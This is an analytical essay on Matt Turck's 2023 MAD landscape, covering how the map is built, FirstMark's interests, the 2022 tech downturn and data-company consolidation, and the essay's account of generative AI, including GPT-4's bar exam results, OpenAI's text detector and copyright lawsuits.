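# Matt Turck's 2023 MAD landscape and its reading of the generative AI boom

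## The map, its authors and the market in which it appeared

The MAD landscape is a map of companies and products in machine learning, artificial intelligence and data, whose initials give it its name. Matt Turck, a partner at the New York venture capital firm FirstMark, has published it almost every year since 2012, usually with a long essay on the state of the industry. The ninth edition, of February 2023, put 1,416 logos on one page and came with a four-part essay. Turck described a technology market in which money had become scarce, with generative AI as the one exception. Generative AI systems produce text, images, code, sound or video on request.

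A venture capital firm raises money from pension funds, foundations and similar investors and buys stakes in young private companies. It profits if some of those companies are later sold or go public at a much higher price. FirstMark describes Turck as an investor in business software. He previously co-founded a search startup that Oracle bought, then worked at Oracle and at Bloomberg's venture arm. He also organises Data Driven NYC, which the firm calls the largest data and AI meetup in the United States. Many founders whose companies appear on the map have spoken there, which gives him unusually direct access to them and some reason to stay on good terms.

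Turck (2012), in *A chart of the big data ecosystem*, credited the idea for the map to a colleague, Shivon Zilis, who had been studying a similar chart of the advertising industry. They meant to use it internally to check that they understood the field, but then decided to post it and ask for comments. Turck immediately noticed three difficulties: many companies did not fit neatly into one category, the page had room for only some of them, and the chart would soon need redrawing. All three have persisted. The map took the name "MAD" in its eighth edition, when Turck and Wu (2021), in *Red Hot*, joked about how crowded the page had become.

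That eighth edition appeared in September 2021, near the peak of a long boom in technology shares. In 2022 interest rates rose, share prices fell and venture funding shrank. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Turck's next map is dated February 2023, and FirstMark's *Announcing the 2023 MAD (Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence & Data) Landscape* (2023) followed on 7 March.

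### How the map works

*The 2023 MAD (Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence & Data) Landscape* (Turck and Zhang, 2023) arranges its map from left to right, roughly as data moves through a company. "Infrastructure", the products that store and move data, comes first, followed by "Analytics", "Machine Learning & Artificial Intelligence", and then the applications that people use. Free, publicly available software has a separate strip, as do data suppliers and consulting firms. Each section contains small boxes of logos, such as "Data Warehouses" or "Speech".

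Putting data tools and AI on one page is a claim about the industry. In *MAD 2023, Part I*, Turck (2023) kept them together because models need data, the same engineers often handle both, and a business has to put its data in order before it can do much with AI. He conceded that one could see them as two increasingly separate worlds.

Most companies appear in one box, for their main product, even if they sell several. The exceptions are the big cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), whose products appear across the page, and a few other large firms such as Databricks, which sells a platform for storing and analysing data. The rule keeps the page readable, but it hides the fact that companies in different boxes may compete for the same customers. Turck thought this was becoming more common as startups widened their offerings.

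Choosing companies for the map became harder as the field grew. By Turck's account, earlier editions favoured large technology companies and startups that had raised several rounds of venture money. For 2023 he deliberately included many more very young startups, because most generative AI companies were only a year or two old and the old criteria would have excluded them. Turck and Wu had already announced in 2021 that they were featuring more early startups than ever before, and the 2023 edition took that policy further, for a different group of companies.

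### What changed in 2023

The team redraws the boxes for each edition, and the 2023 changes suggest where Turck thought AI was going. The 2021 map had three boxes for "MLOps", the tools companies use to build, run and monitor their own machine-learning models. In 2023 Turck merged them into one because the vendors' products now overlapped, and he made room for finished models. A new "Closed Source Models" box held models whose owners keep the inner workings private, and a matching box in the open-source strip held models that outsiders can download and run.

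Many of the new models were large language models, or LLMs. Turck (2023), in *MAD 2023, Part IV*, explained that a language model's basic task is to predict the next word in a sentence. Developers had found that a very large model trained on a great deal of text could also translate, summarise, answer questions and write code. OpenAI's GPT series, on which ChatGPT runs, was the leading example. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere are model developers, companies that train large general-purpose models. Their arrival meant that a business that had once needed tools and a team to train a narrow model on its own data could now pay to use a general one.

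Turck also renamed the "Horizontal AI" box "Horizontal AI / AGI" because a new group of research companies openly said their goal was AGI. "Horizontal" means useful across many industries, and AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual term for AI that could match people at most intellectual work. In *Full Steam Ahead*, Turck (2024) divided the box into commercial and nonprofit AI research, citing the public quarrel between OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk. FirstMark's *The 2025 MAD (Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence & Data) Landscape* (2025) keeps the division under slightly different names.

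The largest addition on the right of the page was a group called "Applications/Horizontal", with boxes for categories such as code, text, images and video. In 2021 the same technology had filled a single category, "synthetic media". Turck warned that many of the newcomers added little of their own to GPT and might not survive. He still gave them a whole group because he thought the category would matter whichever companies lasted. To make room, he deleted the box for security software, reasoning that nearly every security startup now used machine learning and the label no longer distinguished any of them.

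Turck considered adding another box, "LLMOps", for startups that help other companies run language models, but left it out because he knew of too few. A year later he added three boxes in that area, covering testing and monitoring of LLM applications, platforms for building them, and safety and security. He may well have been right that there were few such startups in early 2023. If so, the omission shows how quickly the field grew and how soon a map of this kind goes out of date.

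Turck removed the box for Hadoop, a system for storing and processing very large data sets across many ordinary computers, which had been the emblem of "big data" when the map began. He moved its vendors into "Data Lakes / Lakehouses", the newer stores for raw data, but noted that parts of Hadoop were still in active use. The new infrastructure boxes included one for vector databases, which let AI applications search text or images by similarity of meaning.

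Some of the boxes were speculative, and a few did not last. "Metrics Stores" was added in 2021 and gone by 2023. "Crypto / Web3 Analytics", new in 2023, was gone by 2024, when Turck said it had felt out of place. The AI boxes did better. Several were renamed or subdivided in the 2024 and 2025 editions, and AI took up more of the page each time.

### Whose view it is

Turck stated two biases. He and his colleagues are venture investors, so they lean towards startups. They also work in the United States, so the map probably has too many American companies and too few from Asia, Latin America and Africa, with only a handful of Chinese ones. Being venture investors also makes them more likely to overlook companies that have never sought venture money, however old those companies are. One reader commented under the post that Ab Initio, a data software company more than 27 years old, was missing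 from at least five boxes where it belonged.

A third interest, FirstMark's own investments, is easier to miss. The 2023 essay puts asterisks after certain company names but doesn't explain them in any of its four parts. In the previous edition, Turck and Wu wrote that the mark denotes companies in which FirstMark has invested. Other records are consistent with that meaning. Project A's *Matt Turck*, a conference profile, lists Dataiku, Ada and Synthesia among his investments, and all three have asterisks in the 2023 essay. ONE's *FirstMark Capital*, an entry in a Spanish startup directory, includes the chat service Discord, which has an asterisk in a passing mention of where to find an image generator.

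A reader who does not know that the asterisks mark FirstMark companies will take some of these mentions for disinterested examples. Turck (2023) called Dataiku "a leading enterprise AI platform" in the essay's second part, named Estuary as one of two startups in a "rising generation" of data-integration companies in the third, and illustrated generative AI with avatars made in Synthesia in the fourth. FirstMark stood to gain if any of the three did well. Turck also used asterisks in less flattering contexts, marking Astronomer, another FirstMark company, in a list of firms that had laid off staff.

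Turck also has an interest in the sector as a whole, which no asterisk can mark. He and Wu called themselves "relentlessly bullish" on data and AI in 2021, and he has kept investing in the sector. On *MAD Blog*, he announced stakes in a voice AI company, a defence AI company and a maker of computing environments for AI agents between December 2025 and February 2026. He does not always gain from optimism, because an investor who is still buying benefits from lower prices. His complaints about expensive startups are therefore not disinterested either. His judgements about which kinds of company have a future need more caution than his statements about what companies raised, released or bought, which are easy to check against other sources.

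### What the number of logos measures

FirstMark's announcement said that the map had grown more than tenfold in ten years. The number of logos did rise by that much, from 139 in 2012 to 1,416. *Big Data Landscape, v 3.0, analyzed* (Piatetsky, 2014) gives an outside count from between those two editions, and two later editions extend the series.

| Edition | Entries | How the compilers chose them |
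|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 139 | A first attempt, with room for only some companies |
| 2014 | 358 (Piatetsky's count) | Turck remarked that the field was getting crowded |
| 2023 | 1,416 | Many more very young startups than before |
| 2024 | 2,011 | A "liberal" policy on young startups, some at the seed stage |
| 2025 | About 1,150 | A deliberate cut, to keep the map legible |

The last row shows why these figures should not be read as a census. In *Bubble and Build*, Turck and Kabeer (2025) cut the total by more than two-fifths, although they described the year as an explosion of new companies and products. The count fell while the industry grew because they had changed their minds about the map's purpose. They also gave more space to the largest firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia.

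Similar choices affected the earlier increases too. Part of the increase to 1,416 came from the decision to include younger companies, and Turck attributed much of the 2024 increase to application companies that had begun to call themselves AI companies, many of which he could not filter out. Some logos also represent open-source projects or single products of a cloud provider rather than companies. The counts are also inconsistent. Turck reported 578 new entrants in 2024, but the total rose by 595, and there must have been even more new entrants than that if any company left the map.

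The field had still plainly become much bigger. In 2012 it filled a page with 139 logos, and a decade later the compilers had to leave out many hundreds. But the counts cannot show how fast it grew. Single boxes call for the same caution. Turck took the fullest ones as a guide to where companies would soon merge or fail, but how full a box looks depends partly on where he drew its edges. Merging three MLOps boxes into one, for example, makes a very full box.

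### How investors price a startup

The rest of Turck's argument depends on a few terms from venture finance. Startups raise money in rounds. A small seed round usually pays for a first product, followed by Series A, Series B and so on, which are normally larger each time. In each round, the startup and its investors agree on a pre-money valuation, the company's value before the new money goes in. Turck wrote that in the boom a promising data infrastructure startup commonly raised a $20 million Series A at a pre-money valuation of $80 million to $100 million. At $80 million, the company is worth $100 million after the investment, and the new investors own a fifth of it. Turck and Wu put the normal range a few years earlier at $25 million to $45 million.

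Young software companies seldom make a profit, so investors compare their valuations with sales, usually measured as annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of current subscriptions. Dividing the valuation by ARR, or by a year's revenue, gives the revenue multiple. The boom-time startups Turck describes were often valued at 100 or more times the ARR they expected for the following year. At 100 times, a startup expecting $800,000 of ARR would be valued at $80 million. In early 2023 the best public software companies, such as the data warehouse company Snowflake, traded at 12 to 18 times the next year's revenue, which would value the same startup at roughly $10 million to $14 million.

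A company becomes public through an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange. From then on, its share price changes every trading day. A private company's valuation normally stays at the level set in its last funding round, even if the market has moved since. Databricks had last raised money in August 2021, at a valuation of $38 billion, and that was still its official valuation when Turck published the map a year and a half later.

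## The 2022 downturn and the forecast that data companies would merge or fail

Turck (2023) opened the second part of his essay by quoting what he and Wu had written at the 2021 peak: venture funding was up 157% worldwide in a year, there were 136 new "unicorns" (private companies valued at $1 billion or more), and investors were eager for new share listings. Interest rates then rose in response to inflation. This hurt young technology companies because most of their profits lie years ahead, and investors could now earn more in the meantime from safe bonds.

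Shares of data and infrastructure companies fell 51% in 2022, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 19%. Turck used the data and infrastructure group as the closest available stand-in for the listed companies on his map. By early 2023, the best-known of those listed companies had fallen even further from their peaks. The table gives his figures for their total market value.

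| Company | Peak | Early 2023 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake | $122.94 billion (November 2021) | $49.55 billion | 60% |
| Palantir | $69.89 billion (January 2021) | $19.14 billion | 73% |
| Datadog | $61.33 billion (November 2021) | $25.40 billion | 59% |
| UiPath | $40.53 billion (May 2021) | $9.04 billion | 78% |
| Confluent | $24.37 billion (November 2021) | $7.94 billion | 67% |
| C3 AI | $14.05 billion (February 2021) | $2.76 billion | 80% |

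Turck gave Palantir's peak as "69.89" with no unit, which only makes sense as a market value in billions of dollars. C3 AI had been lower still, but its shares had risen more than 150% in under two months because it was one of the few listed companies that sold only AI.

### Were the shares oversold?

Turck remarked that such companies "could very well be oversold", meaning priced below what the businesses were worth. He was right by a wide margin about Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies. *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (Gerut, 2026) described it as a $430 billion company in early November 2026, more than 22 times its value when Turck wrote. The shares lost about 18% in the month to 1 December, according to *If Palantir Maintains Its Growth, Here's What Its Stock Could Be Worth* (Jadeja, 2026). Even if that whole fall came after Gerut's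 figure, Palantir was still worth about five times its 2021 peak. But $430 billion is about 50 times the revenue the company expects for 2026, a price that reflects a good deal of optimism among investors.

Snowflake is a less clear case. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Snowflake Is Growing Product Revenue at 45%, Four Quarters Running* (2026) put its value at $105.7 billion on 2 December 2026, a little more than double Turck's figure but 14% below the 2021 high. Wheatley's *Snowflake's shares surge as strong revenue growth and guidance outweigh earnings miss* (2026) reported that the shares rose more than 10% in late trading that evening. After a 10% rise, someone who bought at the peak would still be at a loss five years later.

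Snowflake's recovery came from higher sales rather than a higher price for each dollar of sales. In early 2023 the market valued the company at nearly 19 times its product revenue for the fiscal year then beginning, which came to $2.67 billion. In December 2026 it was worth 17 times the $6.23 billion it expected for the fiscal year then ending. "Oversold" is probably too strong a word for the 2023 price, although people who bought at that price did well. Snowflake and Palantir are two of the strongest companies in the table, so they are a poor guide to the rest.

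### The IPO drought and Databricks

With share prices this low, few companies wanted to go public. Turck reported that the money raised in IPOs fell 94% from 2021 to 2022, and the number of IPOs fell 78%. Two of the companies that still went public were on the map. Mobileye, which makes self-driving technology, listed at a valuation of $16.7 billion, far below the $50 billion that its owner, Intel, had once hoped for. Mobileye's value had more than doubled by early 2023, which Turck credited to the low starting price. The database company MariaDB went public by merging with a listed shell company. It lost 40% on its first day and was soon worth less than it had raised from private investors.

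The downturn hurt private companies too. The total value of startup exits (listings and sales) fell from $753.2 billion in 2021 to $71.4 billion in 2022. Funds rely on exits to return cash to their backers, and a fund that cannot do so will struggle to raise another.

Turck repeated the conventional wisdom that the largest private companies would have to list first and reopen the market for the rest. He named Databricks as one candidate, but noted that its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, felt no urgency to list. Databricks was still private in December 2025, when Fortune (2025) described a listing in early 2026 as widely expected, and by June 2026 Ghodsi had ruled out the whole year. Dina (2026), in *Databricks CEO*, reported that he was worried about competing for public investors with SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI, which were preparing to raise more than $200 billion. In early 2023, by contrast,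 a company going public would have found too few buyers for its shares.

Databricks could delay going public because private investors kept paying more for it. They valued it at $43.2 billion in 2023 and at $190 billion in August 2026, when it raised $5 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Databricks Closes $5 Billion Round at $190 Billion Valuation*, put its annualized revenue at more than $7 billion. The valuation was therefore about 27 times revenue, roughly the same multiple as in 2023, when sales were $1.6 billion. The company was still private on 21 November 2026. Dina (2026), in *Databricks valuation talks hit $225bn, nearly 20% above August*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report of talks on another private round. Ghodsi still promised to go public eventually, but said that AI was going through "too much up and down" for now.

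### Startup funding and the valuation problem

Turck put total startup funding in 2022 at about $238 billion, down 31% from 2021, with large late rounds falling the most. "Crossover" funds, which buy both listed and private shares and had especially favored data and AI startups, largely left the private market because listed shares had become cheaper. Generative AI was an exception to the decline in funding.

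The $238 billion that Turck's 2023 essay gave for startup funding in 2022 is not comparable with the total in his next edition. In 2024 he reported that funding had fallen 42% to $248.4 billion in 2023, which implies about $428 billion for 2022, some 80% more than the earlier figure. A chart of the two published totals would therefore show a slight rise in 2023 instead of a steep fall. Turck names no source for either total. The first may cover only American startups and the second startups worldwide, which would fit their sizes. Both essays report a sharp fall in funding, but their percentages cannot be combined into one series.

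The valuations from the boom were a more lasting problem than the fall in funding. Suppose that in 2021 a data startup raised $20 million at a pre-money valuation of $100 million, or 100 times the $1 million of ARR it expected for the coming year. To justify its post-money valuation of $120 million at the early-2023 multiples of the best listed software companies, it would need about $6.7 million of ARR at 18 times, or $10 million at 12 times. If its ARR doubled every year from $1 million, it would take about three years to reach that level, and its investors would only have broken even.

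The comparison is harsh, because a small company that doubles its sales every year deserves a higher multiple than a large one growing more slowly. At 30 times, our startup would need only $4 million of ARR, but that is still four times what its investors had counted on. Turck described founders who were used to raising money at a much higher valuation every six to twelve months. They now faced either a "down round", at a lower valuation than the last one, or being unable to raise money.

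### Why Turck expected mergers and failures

In the third part of the essay, Turck applied this reasoning to what he called "single feature" startups, though he admitted the phrase was perhaps too harsh for companies that were simply young. A typical one was one to four years old and had some good customers, but its ARR was often below $5 million. It had raised money at valuations of 50 to 200 times ARR, was losing money, and had enough cash to last six months to three years. Several other venture-backed startups with good founders were usually building much the same thing.

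During the boom, technology companies bought several overlapping tools at once from data startups, with little interference from their finance departments. Sales held up for part of 2022 even as share prices fell. Then the technology companies cut their spending, and many startups missed their sales targets in the second half of the year. The world's largest corporations also trimmed their budgets for 2023. Buyers with less money and fewer engineers to connect products tend to choose an established supplier whose tools already work together. The startups therefore had to grow faster than before while their customers were buying less.

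Turck expected the best or luckiest data companies to widen their products and survive. Others would sell to a larger company or merge with a rival, mostly in small deals that would disappoint founders and investors. More would go bankrupt than in recent years, although many still had cash and the bankruptcies had barely begun. He saw one encouraging sign in a McKinsey survey, in which 63% of respondents expected their organisations to invest more in AI over the next three years.

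Turck's main example was the modern data stack, a chain of cloud tools from separate vendors. A retailer may keep its orders in one system and its advertising costs in another. A tool such as Fivetran copies both into a central database for analysis, called a data warehouse, from a vendor such as Snowflake. Software from dbt Labs then turns the raw records into consistent tables, and another product draws the charts. The copying and cleaning is traditionally called ETL, for "extract, transform, load", though the newer tools load the data before transforming it. Reverse ETL tools, such as Census and Hightouch, copy data from the warehouse into other software. The retailer might use one to send a list of lapsed customers to its email software.

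Every vendor in this chain wants a profit, and the customer often needs its own engineers to keep it running, so Turck thought the chain was an obvious target for cuts. He described the stack as partly a "de facto marketing alliance" and asked what would happen when the allied vendors had to compete for smaller budgets. New technology was also starting to make some links in the chain unnecessary. In November 2022 Amazon announced a "zero-ETL" connection that makes data from one of its databases available in its own warehouse within seconds. Turck noted that a connection between two Amazon products could not replace ETL by itself, and he thought the category would last a long time.

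People who sold data tools had their own reasons to agree with Turck. In a comment under the essay, someone from Whaly, a small analytics company, praised the passage on the modern data stack, said Whaly included some ETL so that customers did not have to "stitch solutions" together, and asked for the company to be added to the map. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor, later took a similar view of the whole period. He argued in *Why was the Fivetran-dbt merger all but inevitable?* that the early cloud years rewarded specialists, and that the advantage then moved back to companies with broad products and large revenues.

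### What happened to the data companies

A year after the forecast, Turck wrote that the long-awaited consolidation "has not quite happened yet" and that the vast majority of the companies were still around. This counts against the forecast less than it might seem, because startups with up to three years of cash in early 2023 could last until early 2026 without raising more, and many had cut costs to make it last longer. Turck now expected many of them to present themselves as AI companies, and many more to fail without making headlines. This part of the forecast is the hardest to check because quiet closures are hard to count.

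The predicted small acquisitions came in 2023, when Teradata bought the data-catalogue startup Stemma, IBM bought Manta, and ThoughtSpot bought the analytics company Mode for $200 million. Not every small deal was a disappointment. Confluent, which sells software for handling data as it arrives, bought Immerok in January 2023 for a reported $100 million, eight months after Immerok was founded and three months after it raised $17 million.

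Several multibillion-dollar acquisitions followed, though Turck had thought them less likely for the time being. Cisco paid $28 billion for Splunk, whose software monitors computer systems. Private equity firms, which Turck had expected to play an outsized part, bought New Relic for $6.5 billion and Alteryx for $4.4 billion. In 2025 Salesforce agreed to buy Informatica for about $8 billion, and IBM agreed to buy Confluent for about $11 billion. Splunk, Informatica and Confluent were all on Turck's 2023 list of companies laying off staff. IBM's price for Confluent was well above the company's market value when Turck wrote, but less than half its 2021 peak.

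Turck's forecast came closest to being right about Fivetran. His 2023 essay had asked whether it might buy, or less probably merge with, a reverse ETL partner "like Census or Hightouch". Fivetran bought Census in 2025, according to Hevo Data, a competitor. It also bought Tobiko, a smaller data transformation company, but one analyst told TechTarget that dbt Labs still dominated data transformation. Fivetran and dbt Labs signed an agreement to merge on 13 October 2025. *Fivetran and dbt Labs Unite to Set the Standard* (Green, 2025), which announced the deal, put their combined annual recurring revenue at nearly $600 million. They completed the merger on 1 June 2026, according to *Fivetran + dbt Labs Complete Merger to Create the Data Infrastructure* (Green, 2026).

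Both companies led their categories, unlike the struggling startups in Turck's forecast, and investors had valued dbt Labs at $4.2 billion in February 2022. Tunguz attributes the merger to the growth of Snowflake and Databricks, which had become far larger and now sold their own tools for moving data, using technology from startups they had bought, Datavolo and Arcion. If he is right, small acquisitions of the kind Turck predicted helped push two of the biggest independent companies to merge. In the all-stock deal, owners exchange shares and receive no cash, so it is still unclear whether the investors who paid boom-time prices will get their money back.

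In his argument about budgets, Turck did not account for new demand from AI. He discussed AI's effect on data tools only in a short "bonus" at the end of the third part, mostly about chatbots that could write database queries. By late 2026 customers were moving more data into Snowflake because they wanted to use it with AI models, and Wheatley reported that the company's revenue growth had risen from 37% to 43% in one quarter. Fivetran and dbt Labs now describe their combined product as infrastructure for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

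## How the essay explained generative AI and the reaction against it

Turck began the fourth part of his essay by asking whether generative AI was one of the breakthroughs that come every few decades or the logical continuation of years of work. He also asked whether this was the start of an exponential acceleration, or of a hype cycle and a small financing bubble, fed by people desperate for a new platform shift after crypto had disappointed them. (A platform shift is a change in the basic technology on which software is built, as with the PC or mobile phones.) He answered "yes" to all four possibilities.

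The first pair can both be true because a technique may improve steadily for years while its usefulness changes suddenly. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published a few weeks after the essay, describes a model's error in predicting text with the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the computing power used in training and c is the error that no amount of computing removes. Because b is negative, the error falls as C grows. OpenAI fitted this curve to much smaller models, and it predicted GPT-4's final error accurately. By that measure GPT-4 continued an existing trend. But on an American school calculus exam marked from 1 to 5, GPT-3.5 got a 1 and GPT-4 got a 4, which someone who wanted help with calculus would call a breakthrough. The improvement varied by subject, and both models got a 2 in English literature.

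The second pair is easier to reconcile, because investors can pay too much for shares in a technology that works, as they did with internet companies in the late 1990s.

Turck predicted little by answering "yes". He did not say how long the acceleration would last, what might end the hype or which companies would fail when it ended. He also did not say what was growing exponentially. His evidence was a list of recent releases, which shows that a lot was happening but doesn't measure a rate. His answer ruled out the possibility that generative AI would prove to be nothing but hype, but it was consistent with almost any other outcome.

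Turck was more specific in 2024, when he counted generative AI as the third AI hype cycle in 10 to 12 years, after one in 2013–2015 and another around 2017–2018. He also asked whether progress was heading for AGI or a plateau, and left the question open. His case for investing didn't depend on continued exponential progress, because he thought startups would have years of business applying existing models even if progress stopped at once.

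### From deep learning to ChatGPT

Turck traced generative AI back to deep learning, in which networks with many layers of simple calculations learn from examples. The idea is decades old, but progress sped up sharply after 2012. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, a student of the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, led the work on generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. One produces fakes, such as pictures of faces, and the other learns to tell them from real examples.

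Turck considered the Transformer the decisive step. Google researchers published this design in 2017, and it is the source of the "T" in GPT. For each word in a passage, a Transformer calculates how much every other word bears on it. It can do this for many words at once during training, which made much larger models practical. Turck stressed that developers could now use one design for text, images and sound instead of a separate design for each. OpenAI began its GPT series in 2018. The third version followed in June 2020 and had 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

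Turck then listed the systems that followed. The table gives a selection.

| Date | System | Developer | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | CLIP | OpenAI | Matches images with descriptions |
| 2021 | Codex | OpenAI | Writes code |
| February 2022 | AlphaCode | DeepMind | Writes code |
| July 2022 | Midjourney (open test version) | Midjourney | Makes images |
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Stability AI and partners | Makes images |
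| September 2022 | DALL-E 2 (general release) | OpenAI | Makes images |
| September 2022 | Whisper | OpenAI | Transcribes and translates speech |
| September 2022 | Make-A-Video | Meta | Makes video |
| October 2022 | CommonSim-1 | Common Sense Machines | Makes 3D worlds |
| January 2023 | MusicLM | Google | Makes music |

The list mixes products that anyone could try with research announcements, so it overstates how much people's daily lives changed. Turck also left diffusion, the method behind DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, out of his history. Unlike GANs, these models start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left.

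GPT-3 dated from 2020, but the public took notice only in November 2022. Turck attributed the delay mainly to access. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 to developers, who could build it into their own software, while anyone could type a question into ChatGPT. He added that the AI people already used, to unlock phones or sort photos, did one thing each and mostly went unnoticed, whereas ChatGPT felt like a general intelligence.

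This is probably right but incomplete, because OpenAI had also changed how the model behaved, and a chat window on the unmodified model would have impressed far fewer people. A model trained only to predict text may continue a question with more questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 release page says that such a model needs careful prompting even to answer a question. To fix this, the company trains it further on people's judgements of its replies, as it had done with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT.

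### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Turck's essay was about how fast AI was moving, but it repeated others' expectation that GPT-4 would arrive "sometime in 2024", which was at least nine months too late. OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023 (Fortune, 2023), within weeks of the essay. OpenAI said it had already spent six months adjusting the model's behaviour, so GPT-4 existed in some form before ChatGPT came out.

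He also wrote that ChatGPT had "passed the Bar", the licensing exam for American lawyers. Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, had tested GPT-3.5 on a practice version of the multiple-choice section, usually half the total score. They ran 107 sample exams with different instructions and settings, and the model did best when asked to rank its top three answers, getting 50.3% right. Guessing would have scored 25%, and the average student scores 68%. The model reached a passing rate in two of the seven subjects, evidence and torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), but got only 35% in criminal law. Bommarito and Katz concluded that GPT-3.5 was "not yet passing" and thought a language model might well pass within 18 months.

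About ten weeks later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulation of the whole bar exam, including the essays, compared with 213 for GPT-3.5. New York's pass mark is about 266. Bommarito and Katz also worked on this test, with two people from the legal software company Casetext, and Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) announced the result the day after the model's release. Turck's statement was false of ChatGPT, but it would have been true of GPT-4, which came out a few weeks after he made it.

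GPT-4 did pass the bar exam, but OpenAI's claim that it had beaten about 90% of test-takers was too generous. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises a re-analysis by Martínez, who compared the score with more representative groups. GPT-4 came out at the 68th percentile of people taking the exam in July and the 45th percentile of qualified lawyers, or only the 15th percentile of qualified lawyers on the written parts alone.

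### The objections to generative AI

Turck called a backlash inevitable because the technology had moved faster than society, politics, law and ethics. It had already begun, with some schools, programming websites and even AI conferences banning ChatGPT. Kenyan workers who labelled training data had allegedly been exploited, and artists were furious when an AI-generated picture won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. Better models weaken one objection on Turck's list, that AI is often wrong or dull, but they make the worries about jobs and disinformation more serious.

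Turck thought that "hallucination", in which a model confidently states made-up facts, was perhaps the biggest objection to generative AI. In November 2022 Meta withdrew Galactica, a model meant to help scientists, after three days because its plausible-sounding output mixed science with nonsense. Google's market value fell by $100 billion after its chatbot Bard made factual errors in its first demonstration. GPT-4 scored 40% higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy, but OpenAI still warned that it made facts up. In 2024 Turck described hallucination as a big problem for companies adopting AI, and as a market for startups selling software to test models and block bad answers.

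One complaint was that AI would fill the web with dull, formulaic articles written to rank well in search engines. Turck quoted the newsletter writer Jack Clark, who wondered whether models would tie culture to the past or lead to a new remix culture.

Turck explained that models are biased because they learn from an internet full of prejudice. He cited early research in which image generators exaggerated demographic stereotypes, and also reported complaints from American conservatives that ChatGPT was too "woke". Better training data can reduce stereotypes, but it can't settle political disagreements about what a model should say. In March 2023, OpenAI proposed choosing reasonable defaults, letting users adjust them within limits and asking the public where those limits should be.

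Turck's treatment of disinformation has aged worst. He relayed a warning from the AI critic Gary Marcus that propagandists would use ChatGPT to flood social media and build fake websites. In reply he pointed to a new OpenAI tool for detecting AI-written text, which he said was "beating the state of the art". OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) compared the tool only with the company's own earlier detector. On test passages, the new tool caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. If a school ran it on 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, those rates would mean flagging 26 AI-written essays and 81 human-written ones, so about three-quarters of the accused students would be innocent.

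The tool was even less suited to the threat Marcus described. OpenAI called it very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, and most social media posts are shorter than that. OpenAI also warned that people could edit AI text to evade it. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said at the launch that the method "is imperfect and it will be wrong sometimes", according to Fortune. OpenAI withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023, less than six months after releasing it, because of its low accuracy.

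### Programmers and their "pair"

Turck saw that generative AI had upset the long-held expectation that AI would take over dull, repetitive jobs first and creative ones last. He expected generative AI to work alongside people as a "pair programmer" or "pair artist". Both terms come from pair programming, in which two programmers share a computer, one typing while the other reviews. His examples were Jason Allen, who spent 80 hours on 900 images to make the prize-winning Colorado picture, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said GitHub's Copilot already wrote 80% of his code. Turck also suggested that AI might create jobs, and mentioned a marketplace where people sold well-written prompts.

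By 2026 AI did much more of the work of programming than it had in Turck's essay, where OpenAI's Codex turned comments into code or completed a programmer's next line. In September 2026 an American appeals court described the current Codex as a tool that "works autonomously to draft code". Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that month, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer at Anthropic contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

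The 90% figure is a smaller change from 2023 than it looks, because Karpathy was already at 80% and still doing much of the thinking. Anthropic also sells Claude, and its engineers probably use it more than most programmers do. The 45-fold increase matters more, because nobody can check 45 times as much code as closely as before. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work rather than write it. "Pair programmer" was a good description of the tools Turck knew, but at Anthropic the human is now closer to a manager. Neither figure shows whether companies employ fewer programmers as a result, and Turck didn't forecast that.

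### Copyright in court

Turck mentioned two lawsuits. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, and programmers had sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot. The courts have mostly ruled for the AI companies in both cases, but neither case has settled whether a developer may train a model on copyrighted work without permission.

Getty's British case against Stability AI began in January 2023. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains that by the trial, Getty accepted it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom and dropped its claims about training and about the images the model produced. It still argued that the model was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument in the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI*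 (2025) because, as Adde (2026) summarised in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the model's weights, or parameters, had never stored copies of Getty's photographs.

Getty won only a limited finding of past trade mark infringement. In December 2025 it received permission to appeal on the "infringing copy" question, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026.

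The programmers complained that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code almost word for word without the author's name and licence, which many open-source licences require copies to include. Two rounds of dismissals reduced their case to two claims for breach of contract and one under a law against removing copyright notices. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claim about notices, holding that Copilot creates new works that never contained a notice, so it has not removed one. The court declined to consider whether notices were removed earlier, when the code was used for training, because the programmers had forfeited that argument. The contract claims were not part of the appeal.

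In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) called the ruling a big win for programmers and internet users. Mullin wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case.

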